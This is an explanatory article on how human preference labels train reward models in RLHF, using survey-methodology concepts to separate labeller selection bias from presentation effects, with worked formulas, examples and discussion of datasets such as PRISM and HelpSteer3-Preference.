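# Separating selection bias from presentation effects in human preference data

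## How preference labels train a reward model, and how surveys classify error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output instead of on a measure of success that an engineer writes by hand. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, commonly collect these judgements by asking a person to read two responses to the same request and pick the better one. They use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses people will like, and then use its predictions to train the chatbot.

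The choices depend on who makes them and on how the comparison is presented. A pharmacist and a retired teacher may disagree about which of two answers on painkillers is better, and the pharmacist may choose differently if the answers swap places on the screen. Selection bias is the error that arises because the people who make the choices, or the cases the choices cover, differ from the target. The most important target is the target population, the people whose preferences the data should represent. A presentation effect is the difference between the answers the same people would give under two presentations. Presentation covers the position and order of the responses, the wording of the question, the scale, the layout and the available answers.

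*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction, lists instructions and interface design alongside culture, expertise, fatigue and demographics as factors that human judgements vary with. Survey researchers have long separated the two groups of causes, using the term nonresponse error when the wrong mix of people answers and measurement error when the answers themselves are inaccurate.

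### From one comparison to a reward model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. The language model writes two responses to this prompt. Response A is four plain sentences, and response B is longer and uses the word "scattering". A human labeller, instructed to choose the more helpful response, sees them side by side and clicks A. The dataset gains one row containing the prompt, both responses and the labeller's choice, which is called a preference label. Some projects instead ask labellers to rate each response, then derive the preference from the two ratings.

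A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Training adjusts the model until the responses people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected, and the developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that separating these two steps lets developers fit the reward model with ordinary supervised learning and test it by itself, and lets the language model keep improving on material that no person has labelled. A fairly small set of human choices, errors included, therefore steers the language model's behaviour on a very large set of prompts.

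The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = s(r_A − r_B), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and s is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each response a probability of s(0) = 0.5 of winning. If r_A = 2.0 and r_B = 1.2, the gap is 0.8 and s(0.8) = 0.69, so the model predicts that A wins 69% of the time. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding 5 to both scores doesn't change it.

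Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The standard penalty for one label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.37 for a click on A and 1.17 for a click on B. After a click on B, the next training step lowers r_A and raises r_B.

The same formula also gives the reward gap implied by the labels. If 69 of 100 labels favour A, the best-fitting gap is ln(69/31) = 0.80. If 60 favour A, it is ln(60/40) = 0.41. The formula has no term for who labelled the responses or how they were displayed, so a fall from 69 to 60 roughly halves the learned gap whether the developer hired different people or only swapped the order of the responses.

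Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, identify three assumptions behind this procedure: each person has a preference between the responses, the task captures it, and pooling the labels recovers the true signal when people disagree. They think these assumptions hold reasonably well when one response is clearly better, but much less well for abstract or value-laden questions.

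### Total survey error

A survey estimate, such as the share of adults who have health insurance, almost always differs from the true figure. Survey researchers account for this difference with the total survey error framework, which they began developing in the 1940s. In *The total survey error framework*, a section of *Bit by Bit*, Matthew Salganik traces the errors to two sources: whom researchers talk to, and what they learn from those conversations. To estimate what adults in France think about online privacy, a researcher must first infer each respondent's attitude from their answers, which is a problem of measurement. The researcher must then infer the attitudes of the whole population from those of the respondents, which is a problem of representation. Making one of these inferences perfectly does not correct errors in the other.

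*Introducing the Total Survey Error framework* (Pennay, 2014) describes each side as a sequence of steps. Representation runs from the target population to the sampling frame (the list from which researchers draw names), the designated sample, and finally the completed interviews. People can drop out at every step. Coverage error arises when the frame omits people who belong to the target population or includes people who do not. Sampling error is the chance error that comes from drawing one set of names rather than another. Nonresponse occurs when a person in the sample gives no answers at all (unit nonresponse) or skips a particular question (item nonresponse).

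The measurement chain starts with a construct, which is what the researcher wants to know about, and passes through the question and the response to the final dataset. Validity concerns whether the question captures the construct. Response error is the gap between the answer a person gives and the answer the question was meant to elicit. Processing error enters later, when people code, edit or type in the data.

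*Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) gives an example of representation error. Researchers who hand out invitations to a health insurance survey in doctors' waiting rooms will overestimate coverage, even if every answer is truthful, because people in waiting rooms are more likely both to get the invitation and to have insurance. Suppose instead that the researchers draw a random sample, but their question leads some people to count a dental plan as health insurance. The estimate is again too high, this time because of measurement error.

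The framework also separates bias, which is systematic, from variance, which is random. The difference matters for large datasets because collecting more labels in the same way reduces only the variance. Suppose 60% of the target population prefer response A, but a particular labelling pool, looking at a particular screen, picks A 70% of the time. The estimate is typically within about 4.6 points of 70% with 100 independent labels, and within about half a point of 70% with 10,000.

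Some versions of the framework also include interactions between the branches. Smith's *Total Survey Error* includes one between a survey's content and nonresponse. A question can put people off answering, so the questionnaire itself can change the mix of respondents.

### Labelling as a kind of survey

Most parts of a survey have a counterpart in preference labelling.

| In a survey | In preference labelling | Where error can enter |
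|---|---|---|
| Target population | The people whose preferences the reward model should reflect | The developer never states the target |
| Sampling frame | The members of a labelling platform, or a contractor's staff | Coverage: people outside the pool cannot label |
| Sample | The workers whom the developer invites or hires | Sampling |
| Respondent | The labeller | Nonresponse: workers decline, leave or skip |
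| Construct | A quality such as helpfulness | Validity |
| Question | The prompt, the two responses and the instruction to choose | Response error |
| Interviewer | Usually nobody; written guidelines and the interface stand in | Response error |
| Answer options | A or B, sometimes a tie, a scale or a skip button | Response error |
| Coding and editing | Discarding labellers, taking majority votes, turning ratings into winners | Processing |

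Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) offer a similar but shorter table in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers. It has no rows for nonresponse or processing, but both belong in an account of preference data, because the reward model doesn't learn from skipped comparisons or from labellers whose data are discarded. The table also pairs interviewer effects in surveys with annotator effects in labelling. This suits factual tasks, where a labeller records something about an image much as an interviewer records an answer. When labellers say which response they prefer, their own opinions are the data, so they are more like survey respondents.

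The course material also covers which items get labelled. A labelling project samples both people and comparisons, and either sample can be unrepresentative. If all the prompts come from programmers, the labels are a poor guide to what other users want, however varied the labellers are.

The analogy has limits. Surveys mostly ask people about themselves, whereas a labeller judges an object. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put this in symbols. In the classical measurement model, the answer of person i on occasion t is

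Y_it = μ_i + ε_it

where μ_i is the true value and ε_it is random error. Someone who really watches three hours of television a day might report two hours on one occasion and four on another. Supervised machine learning conventionally attaches the truth to the item j that the labeller is judging:

Y_ijt = μ_j + ε_ijt

If each item j has a single true value μ_j, any difference between labellers falls into the error term. That seems fair when the question is whether a photo contains a bicycle, but for preferences it treats real disagreement as noise. Chew and colleagues therefore also allow a personal truth, μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is labeller i's stable departure from the shared view of item j. How much selection can matter depends on which version is used. If all labellers share the same μ_j, a skewed pool does harm only when its members are worse at labelling. If the δ_ij are real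 and the pool's average δ differs from the population's, the average label is biased even when everyone labels carefully.

A survey asks many different questions and then ends, whereas a labeller repeats nearly the same task, often for as long as they like. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter consider that practice might make labellers more careful, or that boredom might make them less careful. The open-ended format also lets some labellers influence the reward model more than others. Someone who completes 2,000 comparisons supplies as many rows as forty people who complete 50 each, and has as much influence as all forty combined unless the developer reweights the data.

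A pollster also has a different purpose from a developer, who wants a model that predicts choices between responses nobody has compared yet, rather than an estimate of a proportion. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter conclude that the labels on any single item need not mirror the population, provided that the dataset as a whole reflects the population's views. Labels could hardly mirror the population on each item with only about three labels per item, which the 2026 course gives as typical for large-scale labelling. If 60% of the population prefer A, a majority of three randomly chosen people will favour A only about 65% of the time. Questions about representation therefore make sense only across many comparisons.

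The word "representative" can cause confusion because survey researchers use it for data whose proportions match the population. According to Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, people in machine learning often want rare groups oversampled so that the model has enough examples to learn from. A dataset that meets one of these standards may not meet the other.

### The survey view in AI research

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter made an early case for treating labelling as a branch of survey research in a 2024 position paper. They based it on two needs that the fields share, accurate labels and a diverse set of labellers.

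To analyse accuracy, the paper borrows a four-step account of how people answer questions, which applies quite directly to comparisons. The labeller has to understand what "helpful" means in the instructions (comprehension), recall what they know about the topic (retrieval), weigh the two responses (integration) and match their verdict to one of the available buttons (mapping). A labeller who finds the responses equally good fails at the mapping step if there is no button for a tie. People also take shortcuts, which survey researchers call satisficing. They skip the instructions and settle for the first acceptable answer.

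Eckman, Plank and Kreuter argue that selection bias arises when people's propensity to do labelling work correlates with their propensity to assign a given label. A keen cyclist, for example, may be more willing than most people to label photos of cars in bike lanes, and more likely to see a violation in them. Survey researchers would normally call this "nonresponse bias", but the paper uses the more general term. It proposes three remedies: recruit more widely, train labellers to judge more alike, or weight the labels statistically. It notes that survey researchers have no interest in the second, because surveys exist to capture differences of opinion. The same objection applies to preference data, since training labellers to agree would remove part of what the developer set out to measure.

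Much of the paper consists of hypotheses. For instance, it reports no known research on whether the wording and reading level of labelling instructions affect the labels. Its best direct evidence that task design changes labels comes from hate-speech annotation. In 2024, the claim that task design also affects preference comparisons was largely inferred from surveys.

Later work has addressed one branch or the other. On the representation side, *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adapts a standard survey correction. The method sorts labellers into groups, compares each group's share of the population with its share of the pool, and copies the labels of underrepresented groups until the shares match. If a group makes up half the population but a quarter of the pool, its labels need twice the weight of an average label.

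Chew and colleagues study measurement, and split labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the stable habits of the labeller and momentary lapses. They find signs of all three in a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. But only four people labelled those pairs, and their task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which is quite different from choosing between chatbot responses. The fitted model also leaves out the instructions and the working environment, so what looks like a labeller's habit may have several causes, as Chew and colleagues acknowledge.

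Ghafouri and colleagues apply public opinion research to preference labels, and argue that developers should check whether an answer reflects a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reach a related position from measurement theory, after reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten people who had worked on annotation teams. They count choosing the better of two AI responses as annotation, and mainly criticise teams for treating agreement between labellers as proof of quality. Labellers can agree because they all misread an instruction in the same way. By the same logic, if every labeller sees response A on the left and labellers tend to favour that side, they will agree more often even though their labels are worse.

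## Why ordinary preference data cannot tell the two effects apart

Suppose a labelling company lets people work on either a computer or a phone. Computers show the two responses side by side, but phone screens are too narrow for that, so phones show response B above response A. For one prompt, 62% of the labellers on computers prefer A, but only 50% of those on phones do. The stacked layout may make people less likely to choose A, or the people who label on phones may have different tastes. Both could be true, and we can't tell from the labels how much each contributes to the 12-point gap.

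Survey researchers ran into this problem when they began to combine survey modes (web, telephone, face to face). In *How can the use of different modes of survey data collection introduce bias?*, Tomova, Silverwood and colleagues (2025) distinguish a mode's effect on who responds from its effect on how they respond. For instance, younger people more often choose to answer online, while people facing an interviewer may give more socially acceptable answers.

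### Two possible answers for each labeller

Let b be the benchmark presentation, whose answers the developer treats as the standard, and let d be another presentation. Here b is the side-by-side layout and d is the stacked one. Each labeller has two potential answers to the comparison, Y_b if they see layout b and Y_d if they see layout d. Y is 1 if the labeller prefers A and 0 if they prefer B, so the average of Y across a group is the share who prefer A.

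G is the presentation a labeller gets. For a labeller on a phone, G = d and the dataset records Y_d. Y_b is counterfactual: it is the answer that labeller would have given in a layout they never saw. In *Evaluating Mode Effects in Mixed-Mode Survey Data Using Covariate Adjustment Models*, Vannieuwenhuyze, Loosveldt and Molenberghs describe the full data as two lines per person, one for each mode, and a survey fills in only one of them. They add that G depends on the design of the survey as well as on the person. A labeller who prefers computers may still answer on a phone if the invitation arrives there first.

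Their definitions, applied to labelling, are:

S = E[Y_b | G=b] − E[Y_b | G=d]

M = E[Y_d | G=d] − E[Y_b | G=d]

The expression E[Y_b | G=d] means the average answer that the labellers who ended up with layout d would have given in layout b. The selection effect S holds the layout fixed and compares two groups of people. The presentation effect M holds the people fixed and compares two layouts. Subtracting one from the other gives

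S − M = E[Y_b | G=b] − E[Y_d | G=d]

which is the observed gap, 62 − 50 = 12 points. Both S and M contain E[Y_b | G=d], the share of phone labellers who would prefer A if they saw the responses side by side. Nobody observes that share, because everyone in the phone group answered in the stacked layout. It also cancels in the subtraction, so the gap holds no information about it.

A small gap can therefore hide large effects. Vannieuwenhuyze, Loosveldt and Molenberghs (2010), in *A Method for Evaluating Mode Effects in Mixed-Mode Surveys*, analysed a Dutch experiment that let people choose between a face-to-face interview, a telephone interview and a web questionnaire. One question asked how often politics seems too complicated to understand, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (frequently). People who chose the face-to-face interview averaged 3.23 and the others averaged 3.04, a gap of 0.19. Using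 a separate sample interviewed entirely face to face, the researchers estimated that the others would have averaged 2.85 in such an interview. That makes S 0.38 and M 0.19, so the presentation effect offset half of the selection effect. On interest in politics, the gap was 0.25 on a four-point scale, and the estimates were S = 0.14 and M = −0.11. Here both effects widened the gap, although the estimate of S was too imprecise to rule out zero.

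### One gap, many explanations

Without a separate sample, a developer can only guess at the missing share. The table shows the results of three guesses for the phone example, assuming half the labellers use each device. The last column gives the reward gap that the Bradley-Terry formula implies from the share of all labellers who would prefer A if shown both side by side.

| Phone labellers who would prefer A side by side | S (points) | M (points) | All labellers who would prefer A side by side | Implied reward gap |
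|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 0 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 62% | 0 | −12 | 62% | 0.49 |
| 70% | −8 | −20 | 66% | 0.66 |

If the missing share is 50%, the layout has no effect and the two groups have different tastes. If it is 62%, the groups have the same tastes and the stacked layout lowers A's share by 12 points. If it is 70%, phone labellers like A more than computer labellers do, but the layout hides this by lowering A's share by 20 points. All three cases produce the same labels, but the reward gap in the third is nearly three times the gap in the first.

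The labels are also consistent with more extreme cases. The missing share could be anything from 0 to 100%, so S could range from −38 to 62 points and M from −50 to 50. Even the direction of each effect is unknown. Statisticians would say that neither S nor M is identified, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions don't determine a single value for either.

Collecting more labels in the same way only reduces chance error, because none of the new labels shows how a phone labeller would have answered if shown the responses side by side. Most existing datasets offer little help with this. Ghafouri and colleagues chose two less common datasets because the more widely used ones rarely include two ratings of the same output by the same person and lack variations in wording. If a dataset doesn't even record which device each labeller used, the developer sees only the pooled figure of 56%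 and has no reason to suspect a problem.

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) demonstrate a similar failure in reward models. They simulated two groups of labellers, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. When each group labelled only its own kind of prompt, all three reward models they trained did well on new comparisons of the same kind. But the models were just under 55% accurate, barely better than guessing, at predicting what one group would choose on the other group's prompts. Accuracy rose as the researchers let each group label more of the other's prompts. The groups here differed in their prompts instead of their layouts, but in both cases the training data had no examples of the combination the model needed to predict.

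Since the labels cannot supply the missing share, an analyst has to bring in assumptions, and the answer can depend heavily on which ones. The later study by Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues used a Belgian survey about surveys, which mailed people a questionnaire and then sent interviewers to those who had not replied. On a question about whether they liked taking part in surveys, the face-to-face group scored about 0.34 points lower than the postal group on a five-point scale. The researchers split this gap in two ways, taking the face-to-face interview as the benchmark:

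- One model relied on age, education and similar traits to account for selection. It gave S = −0.16 and M = 0.18, with neither clearly different from zero.
- The other relied on how pleasant people said they had found the survey to account for the influence of the mode. It gave S = −0.57 and M = −0.23.

Both pairs reproduce the gap of −0.34, but they differ on whether the postal group would have sounded more or less positive in front of an interviewer. Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues find the second result more believable, since people tend to be polite about surveys to the person conducting one. This argument is sensible, but it relies on knowledge from outside the data. Vannieuwenhuyze and Loosveldt (2013), in *Evaluating Relative Mode Effects in Mixed-Mode Surveys*, also compared three separation methods on six questions about surveys and found large differences.

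A developer who has recorded the layout might try a simpler fix, which is to give the reward model an extra term for it:

P(A preferred to B) = s(r_A − r_B + c), where c = 0 in layout b

The best-fitting value of c for layout d is −0.49, which lowers 62% to 50%. The model therefore attributes the whole 12 points to the layout and learns a reward gap of 0.49 for everyone. This is correct only if S is zero. If the phone labellers have different tastes, so that the missing share is 50%, the correct gap is 0.24, and the adjustment has doubled it by ignoring a real difference of opinion.

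Adjusting for the mode can also distort the relationship between two traits. Tomova and colleagues give the example of a study of whether education increases internet use, when both make people more likely to answer online. People with little education who answer online will tend to be heavy internet users, so comparing only online respondents understates the relationship. Epidemiologists call this collider bias. In simulations by Tomova, Silverwood and Wright, adjusting for the mode under strong selection could reverse the sign of an estimate. But they think substantial bias may be unlikely in many practical settings, and the adjustment changed little in their illustration with real data.

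### Error against the target population

S compares two groups of labellers with each other. It can be zero even if the whole pool is unlike the target population, for instance because everyone in it is under 30. And if all labellers use the same interface, there is no second group to compare. A developer who wants to know how far the labels are from the target needs a different calculation. Write E_lab for an average over the people who supply labels and E_pop for an average over the target population. If every labeller sees layout d, then

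total error = E_lab[Y_d] − E_pop[Y_b]

= (E_lab[Y_b] − E_pop[Y_b]) + (E_lab[Y_d] − E_lab[Y_b])

The first pair of brackets contains the selection bias, which is the difference between the labellers' benchmark answers and the population's. The second contains the presentation effect among labellers. In a mixed dataset like the phone example, where only half of the labellers saw layout d, the presentation effect adds half of M to the error.

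Suppose 55% of the population would prefer A to B in the benchmark layout. Among labellers, 68% would prefer A in that layout, but only 58% prefer it in the stacked layout they actually use. The selection bias is +13 points and the presentation effect is −10, so the total error is +3. If the developer switches to the benchmark layout and keeps the same labellers, the error grows from 3 points to 13. If the developer instead recruits a representative pool but keeps the stacked layout, and the layout affects the new labellers equally, the share preferring A falls to 45% and the reward model is trained to favour B.

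The layout may well affect the new people differently, though. Suppose it takes 20 points off A's result among people who skim and has no effect among people who read to the end. If half the labellers skim, the average effect among labellers is −10 points. If only a tenth of the population skims, the average effect in the population is −2. Labellers might skim more than most people because they are paid by the task, or they might have learned through practice to ignore the layout. In the Belgian survey, the model based on survey pleasure implied that meeting an interviewer would have raised the postal group's score on liking surveys by 0.23 points, but raised the face-to-face group's by only 0.06. Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2010 that their measurement effect applied only to people who chose the telephone or the web, and might not apply to the rest.

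The size of the selection bias therefore also depends on how the analyst divides up the error. With the numbers above, 53% of the population would prefer A in the stacked layout. The same total of +3 points is then the sum of a 5-point difference between labellers and population in the stacked layout and a presentation effect of −2 points in the population. Buelens, van der Laan and colleagues at Statistics Netherlands faced this choice in *Disentangling mode-specific selection and measurement bias in social surveys* (2012). They split the difference between a telephone survey and a face-to-face benchmark into nonresponse, coverage and measurement, and noted that there were six ways to do it. The measurement term covered only people with a registered phone number in one version and everyone in another, and the coverage term changed to match.

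Changing the benchmark can also change the practical advice. In *Evaluating Bias of Sequential Mixed-mode Designs Against Benchmark Surveys*, Klausch, Schouten and Hox (2017) assessed telephone, mail and web versions of a Dutch crime survey, each with a face-to-face follow-up for people who hadn't responded. They recommended these designs when the benchmark was a face-to-face survey. When they kept that survey as the standard for who responded but used web answers as the standard for measurement, they recommended mail or web without the follow-up.

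### What randomising the layout can and cannot do

A developer can measure the presentation effect among labellers by randomly assigning each of them a layout. The two groups then have the same tastes on average, so E[Y_b | G=b] equals E[Y_b | G=d] apart from chance error. S is therefore zero, and the observed gap is −M. In the last example, labellers assigned the benchmark layout would choose A 68% of the time and those assigned the stacked layout 58%, a presentation effect of −10 percentage points.

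*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) discusses how working conditions can change a labeller's state. If most labelling on phones happens late in the evening, for example, comparing devices mixes the effect of the layout with that of tiredness. Randomising the layout afresh for every comparison also avoids this problem, because it spreads tired and alert moments evenly over both layouts.

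Comparing the two layouts does not reveal the selection bias, because people who never label give no answers in either one. The results would be 68% and 58% whether 55% or 75% of the population preferred A. The labels from the stacked layout would be 3 points too high if the true figure were 55%, and 17 points too low if it were 75%. Buelens and colleagues similarly note that measuring a survey's error against the whole population would take a follow-up to which everyone responded. They settled for comparisons with a face-to-face survey.

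The timing of randomisation also matters. Buelens and colleagues randomly assigned 8,800 people to a web, paper, telephone or face-to-face survey, but they could still decline. The kinds of people who responded differed between modes, so the researchers still had to estimate selection effects. A labelling project avoids this problem only if it assigns layouts after people have agreed to take part and nobody leaves because of the layout.

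Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the gold standard as randomly allocating prompts and responses across a representative population. Random allocation alone does not make the population representative. They note that in practice, developers often collect preferences opportunistically from users who write their own prompts and then judge the responses.

### Where the response ends and the presentation begins

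Some features could plausibly belong to either side. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the tendency for longer answers to look more helpful among the common sources of error in preference data, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar count length and style among the features that may legitimately determine how much someone likes a response. They treat screen position separately and note that reward models usually assume it makes no difference.

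A workable rule is to treat length or formatting as part of the response if the deployed model will produce it, and as part of the presentation if only the labelling interface adds it. A 600-word response is long wherever it appears, so a labeller's liking for its length is part of the preference, even if it is misguided. But if a narrow column in the labelling tool makes an ordinary answer look very long, the apparent length is a presentation effect.

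Whether formatting is part of the response or a presentation effect depends on the product. Many language models mark headings and bold text with symbols such as asterisks, which software then turns into visible formatting. If both the labelling tool and the finished chatbot do this, the bold text is part of the response. If the chatbot will show users the bare asterisks, the labelling tool has added the bold text, and any extra votes due to it are a presentation effect. A labelling tool can also strip out formatting that users will later see.

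Sometimes the two effects are hard to separate. A labeller with 30 seconds per comparison may pick the longer response because there is no time to check it. That choice depends on both the response's length and the time limit, which is part of the presentation. If the same labeller would choose the shorter response after reading both without a deadline, the change in choice is a presentation effect.

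## Who supplies the labels, and which labels are missing

Selection bias depends on who and what a dataset leaves out. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained on preference labels, relied on 40 labellers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 19 of them gave demographic details. Fourteen of those 19 were under 35, so the share of all 40 who were under 35 could be anywhere from 35% to 88%. Among those with a known country, the Philippines and Bangladesh each accounted for 22% and the United States for 17%.

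Kirk and colleagues built a dataset, PRISM, to hear from a wider range of people. They recruited 1,500 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the UK and the US they used samples matched to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and elsewhere they ran 33 country studies so that no single region would dominate. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. Even so, 65% were white, 59% had a university degree and 48% lived in the UK or the US.

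Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, has more labellers from fewer countries. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a labelling platform, at $28 to $90 an hour. They made 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. A subset of 2,215 labellers is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues reserve the word "representative" not for this subset but for a separate survey of 15,000 people by the polling company YouGov, which also matched education and region. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, mistakenly describes the dataset itself as having 15,000 participants from YouGov.

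The largest of these pools, more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions, labelled NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, supplied the labellers. The mix of countries depends heavily on the task. Americans made up 57% of the labellers for general prompts but only 25% for coding, where 20% were in India and 15% in Egypt. A reward model trained on the whole dataset therefore learns preferences about coding and about general prompts from rather different groups of people.

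The contractors' labels also differ. Scale AI's labellers mostly judged one response clearly better, whereas the labels from Translated, which handled the multilingual prompts, cluster around no preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its labellers to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less in quality. The two groups of labellers may also have different habits. As in the phone example, the labels alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

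### Where people and comparisons drop out

A label must pass through several stages before it reaches a reward model. A person's response propensity, the probability that he or she supplies a label, is the product of the probabilities of getting through each stage, so small differences compound. Someone whose probability is 20% lower than other people's at each of five stages is about a third as likely as they are to supply a label (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

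| Stage | Record the dataset needs |
|---|---|
| The platform reaches some people | Who belongs to the platform, and every eligibility filter |
| Some of them take the task | How many people saw the offer, what it told them, and any known traits of those who declined |
| Some pass the entry test | The test, the pass mark and the answers of people who failed |
| Some stop early | When each labeller stopped, and how many labels each one supplied |
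| Labellers skip comparisons | Every comparison shown, including those without an answer, and the reason for each skip |
| The developer chooses prompts and pairs | The source of the prompts, the sampling rule, and the responses that nobody saw |
| The developer removes labels | The original labels, and the rule that removed each one |

PRISM illustrates several of the early stages. Participants had to be fluent in English and use a laptop or desktop computer. Requiring a computer removed phone layouts as a source of presentation effects, but it also excluded people who only have a phone. The consent form warned that the models might produce biased or harmful language, which may have put off the people such language would bother most. Of the 1,500 people who completed the opening survey, 104 have no conversations in the dataset. They had already described themselves and the AI behaviour they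 wanted, so researchers can at least check how they differ from the people who stayed.

Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the original participants for a new experiment. The count alone does not show whether the other 970 declined, had left Prolific or never received an invitation. These are different kinds of loss, so researchers should also report how many people they invited.

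An entry test can select for opinions as well as skill. Eckman and colleagues write that language tasks are commonly open only to workers who pass a quiz or do well on test items. A quiz on whether a response answers the question screens out people who misunderstand the job, but a quiz on which of two reasonable responses is better selects people who agree with the developer. Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference needed a relevant degree for science prompts and experience as a software engineer for coding prompts. Those requirements make sense if the target is expert judgement, but they would skew the labels if the chatbot's users are mostly beginners.

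People who pass may still contribute very unequally. Kirk and colleagues report that 28 people supplied more than 80% of the feedback in one of Anthropic's early datasets.

A labelling project does not fully control what gets labelled. Wang and colleagues drew their coding and multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had volunteered before April 2023, and filtered out potentially unsafe material. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so the topics depended partly on who took part. Older participants talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

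The responses on offer matter just as much. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot about a bereavement and would like a reply that draws on their faith. If every candidate response is secular, the choice between them can't reveal this preference, however carefully the developer recruited the labellers. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer everyday prompts and sorted the responses by the values they expressed. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses contained one that leaned towards traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised the share to 60%.

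Researchers may also discard labels after collecting them. Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings per comparison, on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better). They kept the three ratings that agreed most and recorded their rounded average. Suppose five labellers give −3, −3, −2, 2 and 2. The recorded label is −3, a strong preference for response 1, although the average of all five is −0.8, a slight preference, and two of the five preferred response 2. Wang and colleagues also dropped comparisons if the three closest ratings were still far apart or if any labeller had marked them as having no valid response. They report very high agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), which they attribute partly to this filtering. Some developers go further and exclude any labeller who seems inconsistent, which can introduce another bias.

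### When missing labels cause bias

Missing labels do harm only if they would have differed from the ones in the dataset. The idea that selection bias comes from a correlation between taking part and giving a certain label has an exact form. Let p be a person's response propensity and Y their benchmark answer, 1 for response A and 0 for response B. People with a high p turn up more often in the data, so the average label is E[pY] / E[p]. Subtracting the population average E[Y] gives the nonresponse bias formula:

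bias = E[pY] / E[p] − E[Y] = Cov(p, Y) / E[p]

The covariance Cov(p, Y) = E[pY] − E[p]E[Y] is positive if people who are more likely to answer are also more likely to prefer A.

Suppose half the population answers with probability 0.2 and prefers A 50% of the time. The other half answers with probability 0.6 and prefers A 70% of the time.

- The mean propensity is (0.2 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.4, and the true share preferring A is (50 + 70) / 2 = 60%.
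- The average of pY is (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7) / 2 = 0.26.
- The covariance is 0.26 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.02.
- The bias is 0.02 / 0.4 = 0.05, or 5 points.

The labels therefore show 65% for A instead of 60%. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a reward gap of 0.62 instead of the correct 0.41.

A low response rate does not by itself imply bias. If the response propensities of both halves drop by half, to 0.1 and 0.3, the covariance and the mean also halve, so the bias stays at 5 points. If everyone answers with probability 0.01, the covariance is zero and so is the bias, even though 99% of people are missing. Bias can also occur when the response rate is high. Suppose 60 people in 100 prefer A and all of them answer, but half of the 40 who prefer B find A so offensive that they close the page. The response rate is 80%, yet A gets 60 of the 80 labels, or 75%, which is 15 points too high. A high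 response rate does limit how large the bias can be, because there are fewer missing answers to change the result.

The bias also varies between comparisons within the same pool. In the worked example, the unequal propensities would cause no bias on a different pair of responses if both halves of the population had the same view of that pair. A pool can therefore be fine for judging travel tips but badly skewed for judging answers about religion. Where people may label as much as they like, p should stand for the expected number of labels each person supplies, because a prolific labeller is counted many times.

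### Three kinds of missingness

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether an answer is missing.

Labels are missing completely at random if the chance that one is missing does not depend on the answer or on anything else about the person or the comparison. Random selection can produce such gaps. In PRISM, the interface chose up to four models at random to answer each opening prompt, so the average participant rated only 14 of the 21 models. If nothing else interferes, the remaining ratings are a smaller but fair sample. One small complication is that the interface dropped any response that took more than 30 seconds, so slow models may have lost ratings on the prompts that were hardest for them.

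Missing at random is a weaker condition, and its name is misleading because the gaps can depend on information in the dataset. Among cases with the same recorded information, however, they must not depend on the missing answer. After the opening turn in PRISM, participants continued only with the model they had rated highest. Ratings of the other models' later responses are therefore missing because of scores that the dataset contains. Analysts can correct for this kind of gap, for instance by weighting.

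Labels are "missing not at random" if, even after accounting for the recorded information, whether a label is missing depends on what it would have been. For example, when labellers close the page because response A offends them, the missing votes would have gone against A.

The same gap can fall into either of the last two categories, depending on what the developer has recorded about the labellers. In the worked example, a developer who knows which half of the population each labeller belongs to can average the two halves' results, 50% and 70%, and recover the true 60%. Without that information, the absent labels are missing not at random, and the developer has only the overall figure of 65%.

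The developer also can't tell from the labels which condition holds. Suppose there are 60 votes for A, 20 for B and 20 blanks. If the blanks would have split the same way as the votes, A's true share is 75%. If they would all have gone to B, it is 60%. If the dataset records the blanks, the developer at least knows that the share is between 60% and 80%. If it records only completed comparisons, the developer can't calculate even that range.

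### Do labellers' characteristics predict their choices?

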